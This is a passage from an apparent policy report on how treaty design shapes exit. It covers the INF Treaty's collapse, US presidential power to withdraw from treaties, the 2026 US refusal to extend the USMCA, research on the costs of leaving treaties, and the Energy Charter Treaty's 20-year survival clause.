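The United States complained about a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. An American opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) states that Russia began developing it in secret in the mid-2000s and tested it at ranges well beyond 500 kilometres. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of violating it. Inspections could no longer help to settle the matter because, although the ban was permanent, the treaty had allowed inspections for only 13 years, until June 2001.

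The alleged violation made it legally easier to leave. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend it if the other commits a material breach. In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared such a breach and gave Russia sixty days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave notice under Article XV and suspended its own obligations (*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 2019). By its own account, it was then free to develop banned missiles at once. The six-month notice period only gave Russia a last chance to save the treaty by destroying its 9M729 missiles.

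The notice period also helped politically, because it made it easier to blame Russia. The European allies were reportedly dismayed when the administration announced its plans in October 2018. By February, NATO's secretary general claimed the full support of all the allies, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called the collapse "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations. Washington had accused Russia of violations before October, so the accusation alone cannot explain the change. The consultations and the deadline for Russia probably helped. When the withdrawal took effect, NATO said in a statement quoted by the U.S. Department of Defense that Russia had been given "a final opportunity over six months".

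Merkel still complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed mainly for Europe's security and left the Europeans "sitting there". Moscow held Washington "fully and squarely" responsible, and Putin suspended Russia's participation on the day of the American notice.

A violation can also give a government a respectable reason to leave a treaty it wants to leave for other reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, Trump had pointed out that China was not bound by the treaty. If China was the main concern, Russia's conduct did little to increase what the United States would gain by leaving (*D* in the earlier model), but it reduced the cost of formal withdrawal (*w*).

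The comparison with 2001 does not show how large that reduction was, because the United States had named no violation then and still met little protest. Russia held back because it wanted good relations and a new treaty. Naming a violation also did not always win over the allies. In May 2020 Pompeo cited Russian violations when he announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. The European Leadership Network (2020) described the European members as dismayed.

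### Russia's missiles after the INF Treaty

After the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, cites a 2019 newspaper report that the United States had told its allies of four 9M729 battalions. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections to show that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and no offensive missiles at American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. The United States later said it was willing to discuss such measures, but it broke off the wider talks when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

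On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in Ukraine. Putin called the strike a test. *Oreshnik in Belarus* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2025) suggests he may have done so because the moratorium covered only deployment. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*). It cited American deployments, including a Tomahawk cruise missile launcher that the US Army had sent to the Philippines in April 2024. On 30 December Russia announced that an Oreshnik unit was on duty in Belarus. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, which had doubted that Russia would station the missile there, points out that the official video of the ceremony showed no launchers or missiles.

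It is hard to say how much of this the withdrawal caused. According to the United States, Russia built the 9M729 while the treaty was in force, so staying in would not have removed it. The withdrawal is more likely to have led to the Oreshnik, since Russia's missile commander traced that missile's development to a presidential decision of July 2023, four years after the treaty ended. But Russia might have developed it secretly even if the treaty had remained in force.

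The United States has used its freedom from the INF Treaty more in Asia than in Europe. In May 2026, its forces in the Philippines fired a Tomahawk from the ground at a target 600 kilometres away, which the treaty would have prohibited. *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States cancelled plans that month to station an intermediate-range missile unit in Germany, after a quarrel between Trump and the German chancellor over the war against Iran. The missiles were meant to reassure Germany, which had lost the treaty's protection.

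### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but has no provision for leaving one. As the University of Michigan Law School's *Treaty Exit* explains, Congress ended four treaties with France in 1798 and often authorized or directed presidents to end others during the nineteenth century. Presidents began regularly ending treaties on their own in the 1920s and 1930s.

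The courts have declined to decide who has the power to end a treaty. When Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued and won in the first court, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979. Four justices considered it a political question, and a fifth thought the case premature because Congress had taken no official action against the president. Two days before the ABM withdrawal took effect, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, but a federal court dismissed their case, partly because they lacked standing.

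Before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Congress passed a law for the 2020 fiscal year that required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other parties notice. The administration ignored this requirement, as the Congressional Research Service's *OLC* describes, and the withdrawal became final on 22 November 2020. The Justice Department's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2020) concluded that the waiting period unconstitutionally interfered with the president's exclusive authority to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy.

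The extra delay could have kept the United States in the treaty. If Pompeo had notified Congress on 21 May, the day he announced the withdrawal, he could have notified the other parties on 18 September at the earliest. The withdrawal would then have taken effect in March 2021, two months after Biden became president, and he could have revoked the notice before then. But the rule could work only if the president obeyed it or a court enforced it.

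In 2023 Congress went further and barred the president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the approval of the Senate or an act of Congress. This was the first law to prohibit a president from unilaterally leaving a Senate-approved treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*. In *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, published by Executive Functions, a former Justice Department lawyer expects the department to rely on the Open Skies opinion to argue that Trump may disregard this law as well.

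A president who wants a fixed-term treaty to lapse can avoid the dispute over withdrawal by not signing an extension. An end date thus removes a possible domestic obstacle to leaving, though that obstacle has so far been weak.

### Whether permanence made the treaties last

The two treaties lasted about twice as long as New START or the Washington Naval Treaty. Permanence may have kept them in force by making any exit an open, deliberate act. The best evidence is that governments that wanted to leave tried to do so jointly. The Bush administration spent most of a year seeking a joint exit from the ABM Treaty, and Russian officials were sounding out a mutual exit from the INF Treaty as early as 2004, according to The Moscow Times. Neither government would have done this if withdrawing alone had no drawbacks.

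The ABM Treaty's thirty years in force are limited evidence that unlimited duration keeps a state in a treaty. Governments tend to choose unlimited duration for limits they already expect to want for a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and the five-year Interim Agreement on the same day in 1972, and meant only the Interim Agreement to be temporary. The ABM Treaty also restricted the United States little for most of that time, because there was no effective national missile defence to deploy. Even in June 2002, Senator Jack Reed argued that the technologies it prohibited were still years away.

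If the American account is right, Russia stopped complying with the INF Treaty long before the United States left it. Russia had looked for a lawful exit but instead secretly built a banned missile while the United States remained bound. The prospect of serious consequences for leaving openly may then have kept the treaty formally in force while encouraging a secret violation.

### What a fixed term would have changed

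If the ABM Treaty had run for ten-year terms, renewable only with both governments' agreement, the third term would have ended on 3 October 2002. That was almost four months after Bush's withdrawal took effect, so he would have gained nothing by waiting. With fifteen-year terms, the first would have ended in October 1987, while Reagan was pursuing the national missile shield he had announced in 1983. Reagan never withdrew, which suggests that for him *D* was below *w*, but he might still have refused an extension if *D* was above *r*, the cost of declining to renew.

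A 25-year term for the ABM Treaty would have ended in 1997, when Clinton was president. His administration wanted to amend the treaty, but Russia could refuse because the old terms continued by default. An end date would have weakened Russia's position, and Russia might have accepted a looser treaty. Putin said in December 2001 that Russia had been ready to modify the existing one. A looser treaty might have given Bush less reason to leave, although his administration was seeking a complete exit by then.

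The INF Treaty would probably have ended sooner with a twenty-year term, which would have expired in June 2008. By March 2005 Russia's defence minister had raised a possible withdrawal with Rumsfeld, and Russian officials were questioning the treaty again in early 2007, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Russia could have let the treaty lapse without giving notice or breaking any rule. It could also have made renewal conditional on extending the ban to China and other nuclear powers, which it had proposed. China opposed such a treaty in 2019 and would probably have done so in 2008. The main reason for doubt is that Russia might have preferred to renew the treaty and cheat, since a lapse would have freed the United States to put new missiles in Europe.

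## The US refusal to renew the North American trade agreement while staying in it

Less than five months after New START lapsed, the United States refused to extend the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). The agreement still had ten years to run, and the United States remained a full party to it. Because the renewal decision came so early, Washington could keep the agreement's benefits without promising that they would last. It is much less clear whether the refusal won concessions, because the United States was also imposing tariffs on both partners at the time.

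### A 16-year term with a six-month exit

The USMCA, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020, keeps most trade among the three countries free of duty. Under Article 34.7, printed in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), the agreement ends after 16 years unless all three parties confirm that they want a new 16-year term. A commission of trade ministers holds a joint review on the sixth anniversary, when each head of government states in writing whether to extend. If any leader declines, the commission meets every year for the rest of the term, and the three leaders can still extend the agreement at any time.

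Article 34.6 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice without giving a reason, and the agreement then continues between the other two. A new term would not have limited this right. The table shows what each US option on 1 July 2026 would have meant. The 2042 date comes from Steptoe's *North American trade at a crossroads on the deadline of USMCA review* (2026).

| American choice | End date for the United States | Effect on Canada and Mexico | Next review |
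|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the extension | 2042 | Same end date | By July 2032 |
| Decline the extension | 1 July 2036, unless all three later agree to extend | Same end date | Every year |
| Give notice of withdrawal | 1 January 2027 | Agreement continues between them | None for the United States |

The first Trump administration proposed that the agreement expire after five years unless all three parties chose to extend it, according to the Baker Institute's *A New Chapter in Trade*. Canada and Mexico objected that this would create uncertainty for investors, and the three agreed to a 16-year term with an early review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), no earlier American free trade agreement had such a clause.

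Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, told Congress in 2019 that the clause would keep the United States from having "permanently given away its economic leverage". Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) puts more weight on political accountability. It says supporters wanted governments to defend and update the agreement regularly, and that the possibility of expiry was mainly an incentive to hold the reviews.

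### The decision of 1 July 2026

Canada and Mexico both asked for the extension. Canada's minister for trade with the United States, Dominic LeBlanc, supported it in a letter of 1 June. The Mexican president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said on 30 June that she had signed a letter requesting another 16 years. The three governments met online the next day. The current US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, announced in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026) that Washington had declined to renew the USMCA "in its current form" and that the agreement remained in force.

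The agreement's term had been running since 2020, and the United States declined to extend it. The decision therefore did not start a decade-long countdown, although Insurance Journal's *US Declines to Extend North American Trade Deal* (2026) reported that it did. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that every right and obligation under the agreement continued, including the preferential tariffs and dispute settlement procedures.

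Three weeks later, in *Opening Statement by Ambassador Greer Before the Senate Finance Committee*, Greer (2026) justified the refusal by pointing to trade deficits. Between 2020 and 2024, the American deficit with Mexico grew from $110 billion to $168 billion, and the deficit with Canada grew from $13 billion to $61 billion. Some members of Congress and industry groups welcomed his decision to negotiate first, but Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House trade committee, complained of "more trade chaos".

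### Why the United States did not withdraw

Before the review, President Trump seems to have been considering withdrawal, according to reports discussed in the Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Mexico City*. If he had given notice on 1 July, the United States would have left the agreement by the new year.

Withdrawing from the agreement would have been expensive for the United States. Blanco (2026), in *What ‘Not Renewed’ Means*, reports that Mexico and Canada each bought about 15 per cent of American goods exports in 2025. American content accounts for an estimated 30 cents of every dollar of manufactured goods that the United States imports from Mexico, so barriers to those imports also hurt American suppliers. Canada and Mexico would have kept their preferences for each other, while American exporters would have lost theirs in both countries.

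Refusing to renew would have none of these consequences for ten years, and the president could reverse the decision with a letter. Refusing also avoided a dispute with Congress, which has the constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce and had approved the USMCA by statute. The law required the administration only to consult Congress and report to it on the extension.

In the model at the start, refusing an extension and leaving are a single act. Under the USMCA they are ten years apart, so a state that would lose by leaving (a negative *D*) loses almost nothing by refusing. The refusal is then a bargaining move and only weak evidence of whether the state wants to leave.

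### What the shorter horizon does to investors

Suppose a company plans a factory in Mexico that will open in 2028 and take twelve years to pay for itself through sales to the United States. It needs duty-free access until 2040, so an agreement that ends in 2036 is too short, while one that ends in 2042 is long enough. The company could avoid this risk by building in the United States, so the uncertainty hurts the partner countries most, although it also affects American firms with plants there.

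However, the United States could always withdraw on six months' notice, so it had never guaranteed access for longer than that. The refusal changed what investors could reasonably expect without changing the agreement's guarantees. The Atlantic Council's *In renegotiating the USMCA, Mexico should neither rush nor stall* goes further, arguing that the agreement gives investors no certainty because it does not restrict the president's other tariff powers.

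Nobody appears to have measured the refusal's effect on investment. The most relevant figures come from before July 2026:

- An official of the UN's economic commission for Latin America thought that uncertainty over tariff threats had probably caused a 21 per cent fall in foreign investment in Mexico in the first quarter of 2025, according to Mexico News Daily (2025).
- Cañas, Torres and Morales-Burnett (2025), in *Mexico’s economy contracts in third quarter, outlook weakens further*, found that investment pulled back in the third quarter of 2025 amid uncertainty about American trade policy.
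- Foreign investment in Mexico reached a first-quarter record of $23.6 billion in 2026, but only $1.7 billion of that was new investment, according to OMFIF's *What the USMCA non-extension means for North America* (2026). Most of the rest was profit that companies already in Mexico had reinvested.

New investment was therefore weak before the United States refused to renew. OMFIF, a research group on central banking and economic policy, expects the refusal to push investors towards shorter, safer projects. This forecast will be hard to test because new American tariffs followed within weeks.

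### What Washington asked for and obtained

Seven months before the review, Greer (2025) said in *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* that he would recommend renewal only if the partners resolved a long list of complaints. He wanted Mexico to enforce its labour laws better, change its energy policies and reduce the use of parts from outside the region. He wanted Canada to improve access for American dairy products, end provincial bans on American alcohol and change its laws on online streaming and news. He asked both countries to accept stricter rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from North America to qualify for duty-free treatment. He also wanted ways to penalize companies that moved production out of the United States.

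By then Mexico and Canada had both made concessions. Mexico had reformed its intellectual property rules, simplified its requirements for medical devices and telecommunications equipment, and drafted a law to screen foreign investment for security risks. Its Senate had approved higher tariffs on more than 1,400 products from countries with which it had no trade agreement, including China. Canada had acted on its digital services tax, which would have cost American companies billions, and had lifted retaliatory tariffs on over $20 billion of American exports.

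These concessions followed the tariffs that Trump imposed on both countries in February 2025. The approaching review may have contributed, since Greer's office tried to settle specific complaints with Mexico before the review began. Greer acknowledged that the larger structural issues remained.

#### Mexico after the refusal

The United States and Mexico held two rounds of talks before July and a third that month. In September, Baker Pineda (2026), in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, judged that they were close to an interim deal and warned that whatever Mexico conceded for tariff relief could become the baseline for North America. An AI-generated digest on the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reports that Mexico has recently created a mechanism to screen foreign investment and improved its monitoring of steel and aluminium imports. In December 2025, Greer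 had already described investment screening and aluminium monitoring as under way, so the refusal may have hastened these measures but did not prompt them.

On 2 December 2026 Greer said that the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, due in Florida on 14 and 15 December, offered an opportunity for interim deals with both partners, though technical work might remain. BNN Bloomberg's *Mexico wants lower U.S. autos, metals tariffs, exemptions from future duties* (2026) reports that Mexico's ambassador in Washington, Roberto Lazzeri, set out his government's two conditions the same day, neither of which included a new 16-year term. Mexico wanted lower American tariffs on cars (then 25 per cent) and metals (then 50 per cent), and exemption from any new tariffs under the American law on unfair trade practices.

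#### Canada after the refusal

The United States imposed tariffs on Canada instead of concluding a deal with it. On 20 July Trump announced duties of 50 per cent on certain Canadian goods under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows penalties against countries that discriminate against American commerce. According to Covington's *Section 338 Tariffs on Canada Take Effect as Canada Announces Retaliatory Response* (2026), Trump announced on 18 August that the two countries had reached an agreement and postponed the tariffs until 22 August so that negotiators could finish it.

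NFFS's *U.S.-Canada Tariff Update* (2026) lists some of the terms under discussion. The United States would cut its tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium to 25 per cent, and Canada would lift its retaliatory tariffs and change its handling of dairy and alcohol. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, suspended the talks on 21 August. He later said that Washington had tried to limit Canada's freedom to make trade agreements with other countries and had threatened its protections for language and culture. Greer disputed parts of this account.

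The new tariffs covered about $20 billion of goods, or 5 per cent of Canada's exports to the United States. Carney promised to match them dollar for dollar. He also accused the United States of using economic integration as a weapon, as Wiseman and Gillies (2026) report in *‘You’re at war when you get attacked’*. Greer had already blamed Canada for retaliating against earlier American tariffs and for showing too little ambition in the talks. The two sides argued mainly about tariffs, and the refusal to renew attracted much less blame.

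In November, Carney and Sheinbaum reaffirmed that they wanted to renew the agreement. Carney described his talks with Washington as "two steps forward, one step back". *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reports that Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, told parliament to prepare for a future without fully tariff-free trade. By early December, the United States had not signed an interim deal with either country or agreed to a new term.

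### Whether the leverage came from the clause or the tariffs

There is a good case that the review clause gave Washington leverage that a right to withdraw could not. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that NAFTA had become badly out of date largely because only a threat to withdraw could force a renegotiation. Such a threat alarms industries in the country making it, and the other side may not believe it. A threat to withhold renewal is easier to believe because carrying it out would do that country little harm.

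The power to refuse an extension is also legally secure, because the USMCA leaves that decision to each head of government. By contrast, in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed by declaring the trade deficit a national emergency, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and he had to find other legal grounds for new ones.

But most of the pressure seems to have come from tariffs. The Section 338 duties apply even to goods that meet the USMCA's rules of origin, according to Gowling WLG's *Section 338 tariffs take effect* (2026). Trump could therefore take away much of what the agreement gave Canadian exporters without changing its end date. LeBlanc, like Lazzeri, gave priority to relief from American tariffs. Brookings also notes that the review became entangled with tariffs, migration and drug trafficking, all of which the governments could have negotiated without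 the review.

Greer's own testimony gives another reason for doubt. He said Trump had used the renegotiation of NAFTA to make Canada and Mexico ban imports produced with forced labour. NAFTA had no review clause, so the United States obtained those bans, and the USMCA itself, without one.

The withdrawal right also reduces what the United States can get in exchange for renewal. If Canada made large concessions for a new 16-year term, the United States could still leave six months later. Canada and Mexico would presumably concede more for a commitment on tariffs, which would help their exporters immediately. Tapia (2026), in *El reto de México es cerrar un acuerdo arancelario*, makes the related point that companies care how long they can rely on a tariff rate as well as how low it is.

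The clause probably affected the timing and agenda of the talks more than their outcome. It gave Greer a date by which to collect complaints, and his office received 1,514 written comments and heard nearly 150 witnesses. Its effect may grow as 2036 approaches, because a distant loss counts for less than an immediate one. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a loss that begins in ten years counts about half as much as the same loss beginning today.

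### Where a trade treaty differs from a security treaty

Refusing early to renew works better in a trade treaty than in an arms treaty, because investors react to an end date long before it arrives. The state with the largest market can unsettle its partners' investors immediately while its own exporters keep their access. In an arms treaty, an early refusal would give rivals time to prepare. If the United States had announced in 2016 that it would never extend New START, Russia would have had years to plan a larger arsenal while the United States remained bound by the treaty.

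Trade concessions are also easier to divide than arms limits. Negotiators can cut a tariff from 50 to 25 per cent, exempt one industry or match a penalty dollar for dollar. In the worked example of a bargain over arms limits, a side could lose more security than its rival gained, which leaves less room for such exchanges.

A trading state can also withdraw some benefits and keep others. The United States raised duties on a twentieth of its imports from Canada while the USMCA stayed in force. Russia did something similar when it stopped New START inspections but kept to the limits on warheads. But exceeding those limits would have given the United States a reason to build more warheads too. Persuading a rival to dismantle new weapons is harder than cancelling a tariff, which a later government can do in a day.

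## What leaving costs, and how the Energy Charter Treaty binds states that have left

The United States could decline to renew the USMCA without losing much because it remained a party. A state that leaves a treaty altogether loses more. One consequence researchers have measured is that, for years afterwards, the remaining members join fewer treaties with it. The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in energy, imposes a heavier burden by continuing to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Italy and the European Union left anyway, but this rule limited what they gained by leaving.

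### How often states leave

Almost every treaty gives its parties some lawful relief from their obligations. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a random sample of 234 agreements. She found escape clauses, which let a party set aside some obligations for a time without leaving, in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date. The smaller sample cited at the start, in which exit clauses were less common, comes from *Exit, No Exit* by Koremenos and Nau (2010). Most treaties in that sample had only two parties, and Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with more parties.

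Negotiators have a practical reason to include end dates. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. Governments may bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer.

States use their exit rights regularly but sparingly. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compared exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 with 32,021 ratifications and found about one exit for every 21. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Of those concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had lost at least one, compared with 3.5 per cent of all the treaties studied.

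Many of these exits were routine. A state that ratifies certain revised labour conventions, for example, automatically leaves the older versions. The counts also omit threatened withdrawals that never happened. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, obtained the changes it wanted, and withdrew the notice before it took effect. Helfer adds that his data cannot show whether some states leave more often than others, so they cannot show whether powerful states do.

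### What leaving does to later cooperation

The best measurement of what a state loses by leaving a treaty comes from *Damaged Relations*, by the political scientist Averell Schmidt (2023). He used United Nations records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. He excluded coordinated exits, such as the joint ending of the Warsaw Pact, and kept the cases in which one state left while others remained bound. Because one exit often prompts more, he studied only the first from each treaty, which left 222 cases.

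For each case, he compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states that had never joined it. He matched the states on their trade and earlier treaty-making with the departing state, among other things. He then counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties each state joined every year. If the two groups had followed the same trend before the exit, a gap that opened afterwards would probably be due to the exit.

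Over the seven years after a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with that state than the comparison group did. The shortfall was 5.3 per cent after one year and peaked at 9.8 per cent after four. For a typical treaty in the study, which had about 25 members, the estimate implies 29 fewer ratifications over the seven years than the 368 expected otherwise.

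The other states did not change their behaviour, although they could also see the withdrawal. Schmidt infers that leaving damages a state's relations with the treaty's remaining members in particular, rather than simply giving it a general reputation for unreliability. A leading state should therefore lose more by leaving a treaty that includes its allies than by leaving one with only a rival, with which it may have little other cooperation to lose.

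This is also one of the few studies that separate powerful states from the rest. Cooperation fell more when a major power left, perhaps because such exits attract more attention. It also fell more after exits from treaties with many members and from the charters of international organizations. Exits from economic and security treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects much more than exits from human rights and environmental treaties did.

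These results suggest that *w*, the model's cost of formal withdrawal, is real and may rise with a state's power. They do not show that it is large enough to stop a determined state. A shortfall of 8 per cent in new ratifications is spread over years and many subjects, so a government that expects a large military or economic gain might readily accept it. Schmidt warns against ignoring this loss, since powerful states also need partners to get what they want.

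The evidence is thinnest for security treaties, which account for only nine of the 222 exits. The study also leaves out two-party treaties, so it does not cover the American exits from the ABM and INF treaties. Schmidt therefore looked closely at France, which left NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but some still sought harsher terms to punish France. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until President Charles de Gaulle died in 1970, and the effect had disappeared by 1972. Across the full set, a change of leader made little difference, so France may be an exception.

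Leaving can also benefit a state. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but hinders negotiations elsewhere. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, and rejoined each after it had changed.

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 international organizations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when others had already left, and that nationalism was not the main cause. They also found democracies more likely to leave than other states, as Huikuri and Shim note. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that governments often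 use exit to negotiate changes, and that leaving damages their reputation and loses them cooperation.

These studies measure what happens when a state leaves a treaty that continues without it, but none compares those states with states that let a treaty expire. The claim that *r*, the cost of declining to renew, is usually smaller than *w* therefore rests on cases and reasoning. Declining to renew can also be hard to distinguish from withdrawing. In September 2012 South Africa announced that it would not renew its investment treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, which was due to expire the following March. Huikuri and Shim discuss this as an exit, though it was equally a refusal to extend.

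### Whether defaults reach a determined state

Even if a state loses little by withdrawing, an extension rule might still keep it in a treaty through inertia. The best evidence for this comes from a different kind of clause, which lets states accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. *Treaty Options* (2013), by the legal scholar Jean Galbraith, compares two versions of this clause. In some treaties, a state accepts jurisdiction only if it makes a separate declaration or joins a separate protocol, while in others it accepts jurisdiction by joining the treaty unless it files a reservation.

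Both designs let a state choose with little more than a short document. Yet few states opted in under the first design, while most under the second did not opt out. Galbraith argues that this difference is too large to be explained by states carefully weighing their interests, but that research on how people respond to defaults can explain it. Part of the difference may also arise because negotiators make jurisdiction the default when they already expect most members to accept it.

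Even if the whole difference is due to the default, it mostly concerns states with little at stake. Filing a reservation takes little effort, so a government that does not file one probably does not mind the court's jurisdiction very much. A state that does mind can file a reservation or withdraw, and the United States has done both. It joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 with a reservation requiring its consent before any case against it could go to the court. It had already withdrawn from the court's general compulsory jurisdiction, and in 2005 it left a protocol that gave the court jurisdiction over consular disputes. Helfer notes that it claimed to leave the protocol with immediate effect, although the law on treaties without an exit clause requires twelve months' notice.

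Automatic continuation may therefore keep many lukewarm members in a treaty, which is valuable where broad membership matters. But it does little to stop a state that has decided to leave.

### How the Energy Charter Treaty works

Western European governments promoted the Energy Charter Treaty after the Cold War to protect their companies' investments in the former Soviet bloc. It lets a foreign investor bring a claim against a government directly before an arbitration tribunal. The treaty has no end date, so it has no extension rule. Under Article 47, a state that has been a party for five years may give notice of withdrawal at any time without stating reasons, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. For another 20 years, the treaty still protects investments made before the withdrawal took effect, both foreign investments in the departing state and its own companies' investments in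 the remaining members.

| Party | Notice | Withdrawal took effect | Protection of existing investments ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2014 | January 2016 | January 2036 |
| France | December 2022 | December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Germany | December 2022 | December 2023 | December 2043 |
| European Union | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2045 |

For new investments, then, Italy was free about a year after its notice. For existing ones it will have waited 21 years.

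### Italy and the Rockhopper case

The British oil company Rockhopper acquired the rights to Ombrina Mare, an oil field off Italy's Adriatic coast, in 2014. Italy's withdrawal from the treaty took effect at the start of 2016, as did a ban on new oil and gas production within 12 nautical miles of the coast. Later in January, the Italian government refused Rockhopper permission to produce from the field.

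Rockhopper brought its claim in 2017, more than a year after Italy left the treaty. The survival clause allowed the claim because Rockhopper had invested before Italy withdrew. In August 2022 the tribunal ordered Italy to pay €190 million plus interest.

Italy did not have to pay the award. A review committee annulled it in June 2025 because one of the three arbitrators had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. The annulment concerned the tribunal's membership, so it did not weaken the survival clause. The rules of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, allow either side to submit the dispute to a new tribunal after an annulment.

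### The European Union's attempt to switch off the clause

By 2022 several European governments had concluded that the treaty could make it expensive to close coal, oil and gas projects. The members had negotiated a reform that would have let the EU end protection for existing fossil-fuel investments after about ten years. Staying in the reformed treaty would therefore have ended protection sooner than leaving, after which these investments would stay protected for 20 years. France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland announced that they would leave anyway, and the EU followed.

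The EU has tried to shorten the period in which investors from one member country can bring claims against another member country. In 2021 its Court of Justice held in *Komstroy* that the treaty's arbitration clause does not apply to these disputes. In June 2024 the EU and all its members except Hungary declared that the clause had never applied to them and that the survival clause could not extend it to them after a country leaves.

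Whether this works depends on who decides. Courts in the EU must follow *Komstroy*, but most arbitration tribunals have rejected the argument, and investors can try to collect their awards in courts elsewhere. General treaty law gives the EU some support. Helfer explains that the parties to a treaty may waive its exit conditions if all of them consent. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention also lets some parties change a treaty among themselves if this does not affect the other parties' rights.

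In 2020, 23 EU governments agreed to end about 130 two-party investment treaties among themselves, along with the treaties' survival clauses. This was simpler than changing the Energy Charter Treaty because each treaty needed the consent of only two governments. The Energy Charter Treaty has members outside the EU, including Japan, Switzerland and Turkey, whose investors keep their protection whatever the EU declares. British companies such as Rockhopper also keep theirs, since the United Kingdom has left the EU. A group of states that all want to end a survival clause may therefore remove part of it, which a state leaving alone cannot do.

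### What a survival clause adds to the exit cost

A survival clause makes leaving more expensive in a way that notice and renewal rules do not. A notice period delays a state's exit, usually by months, whereas a survival clause leaves the state open to financial claims after it has left. Private investors can bring these claims themselves, without waiting for their own governments to decide that a dispute is worth pursuing. In an arms treaty, or an AI agreement that required a departing state to dismantle equipment, other governments would have to enforce the obligation.

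A survival clause can also change how much the extension rule matters. In the earlier example, declining to renew costs 2 and withdrawing costs 5. Suppose the clause adds obligations worth 10.

| Survival clause | Cost of declining to renew (*r*) | Cost of withdrawing (*w*) | Gains from leaving for which the extension rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | Between 2 and 5 |
| Applies only after withdrawal | 2 | 15 | Between 2 and 15 |
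| Applies after lapse or withdrawal | 12 | 15 | Between 12 and 15 |

If the survival clause applies only after withdrawal, states can avoid it by letting the treaty lapse, so a rule that prevents lapse matters to many more states. If the clause applies however the treaty ends, the extension rule decides the outcome over a range no wider than before. A state that would gain 8 by leaving then stays under every extension rule because of the survival clause. Many investment treaties have this second kind of clause, which protects investments made before the treaty terminates.

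A state that would gain 40 still leaves in every row of the table. Governments have also accepted the charge in practice. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations of two-party investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, including 75 by India, 25 by Ecuador and 21 by Indonesia. The charge shrinks over time because the clause does not cover new investments and the old ones wear out or close.

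Awards are also hard to collect from a powerful state. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaching the Energy Charter Treaty. Russia, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it, refused to pay and fought the award in the Dutch courts for a decade, while the shareholders pursued its property in several countries. A successful claim under a survival clause leads to the same kind of award, so a state can give less weight to the cost of leaving if it has few assets abroad that can be seized, or if it can retaliate against those who seize them.

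### Who agrees to an expensive exit

A high exit cost would matter most for the states that are least likely to accept one. Meyer points out that rising states want either an easy exit or compensation for giving it up.

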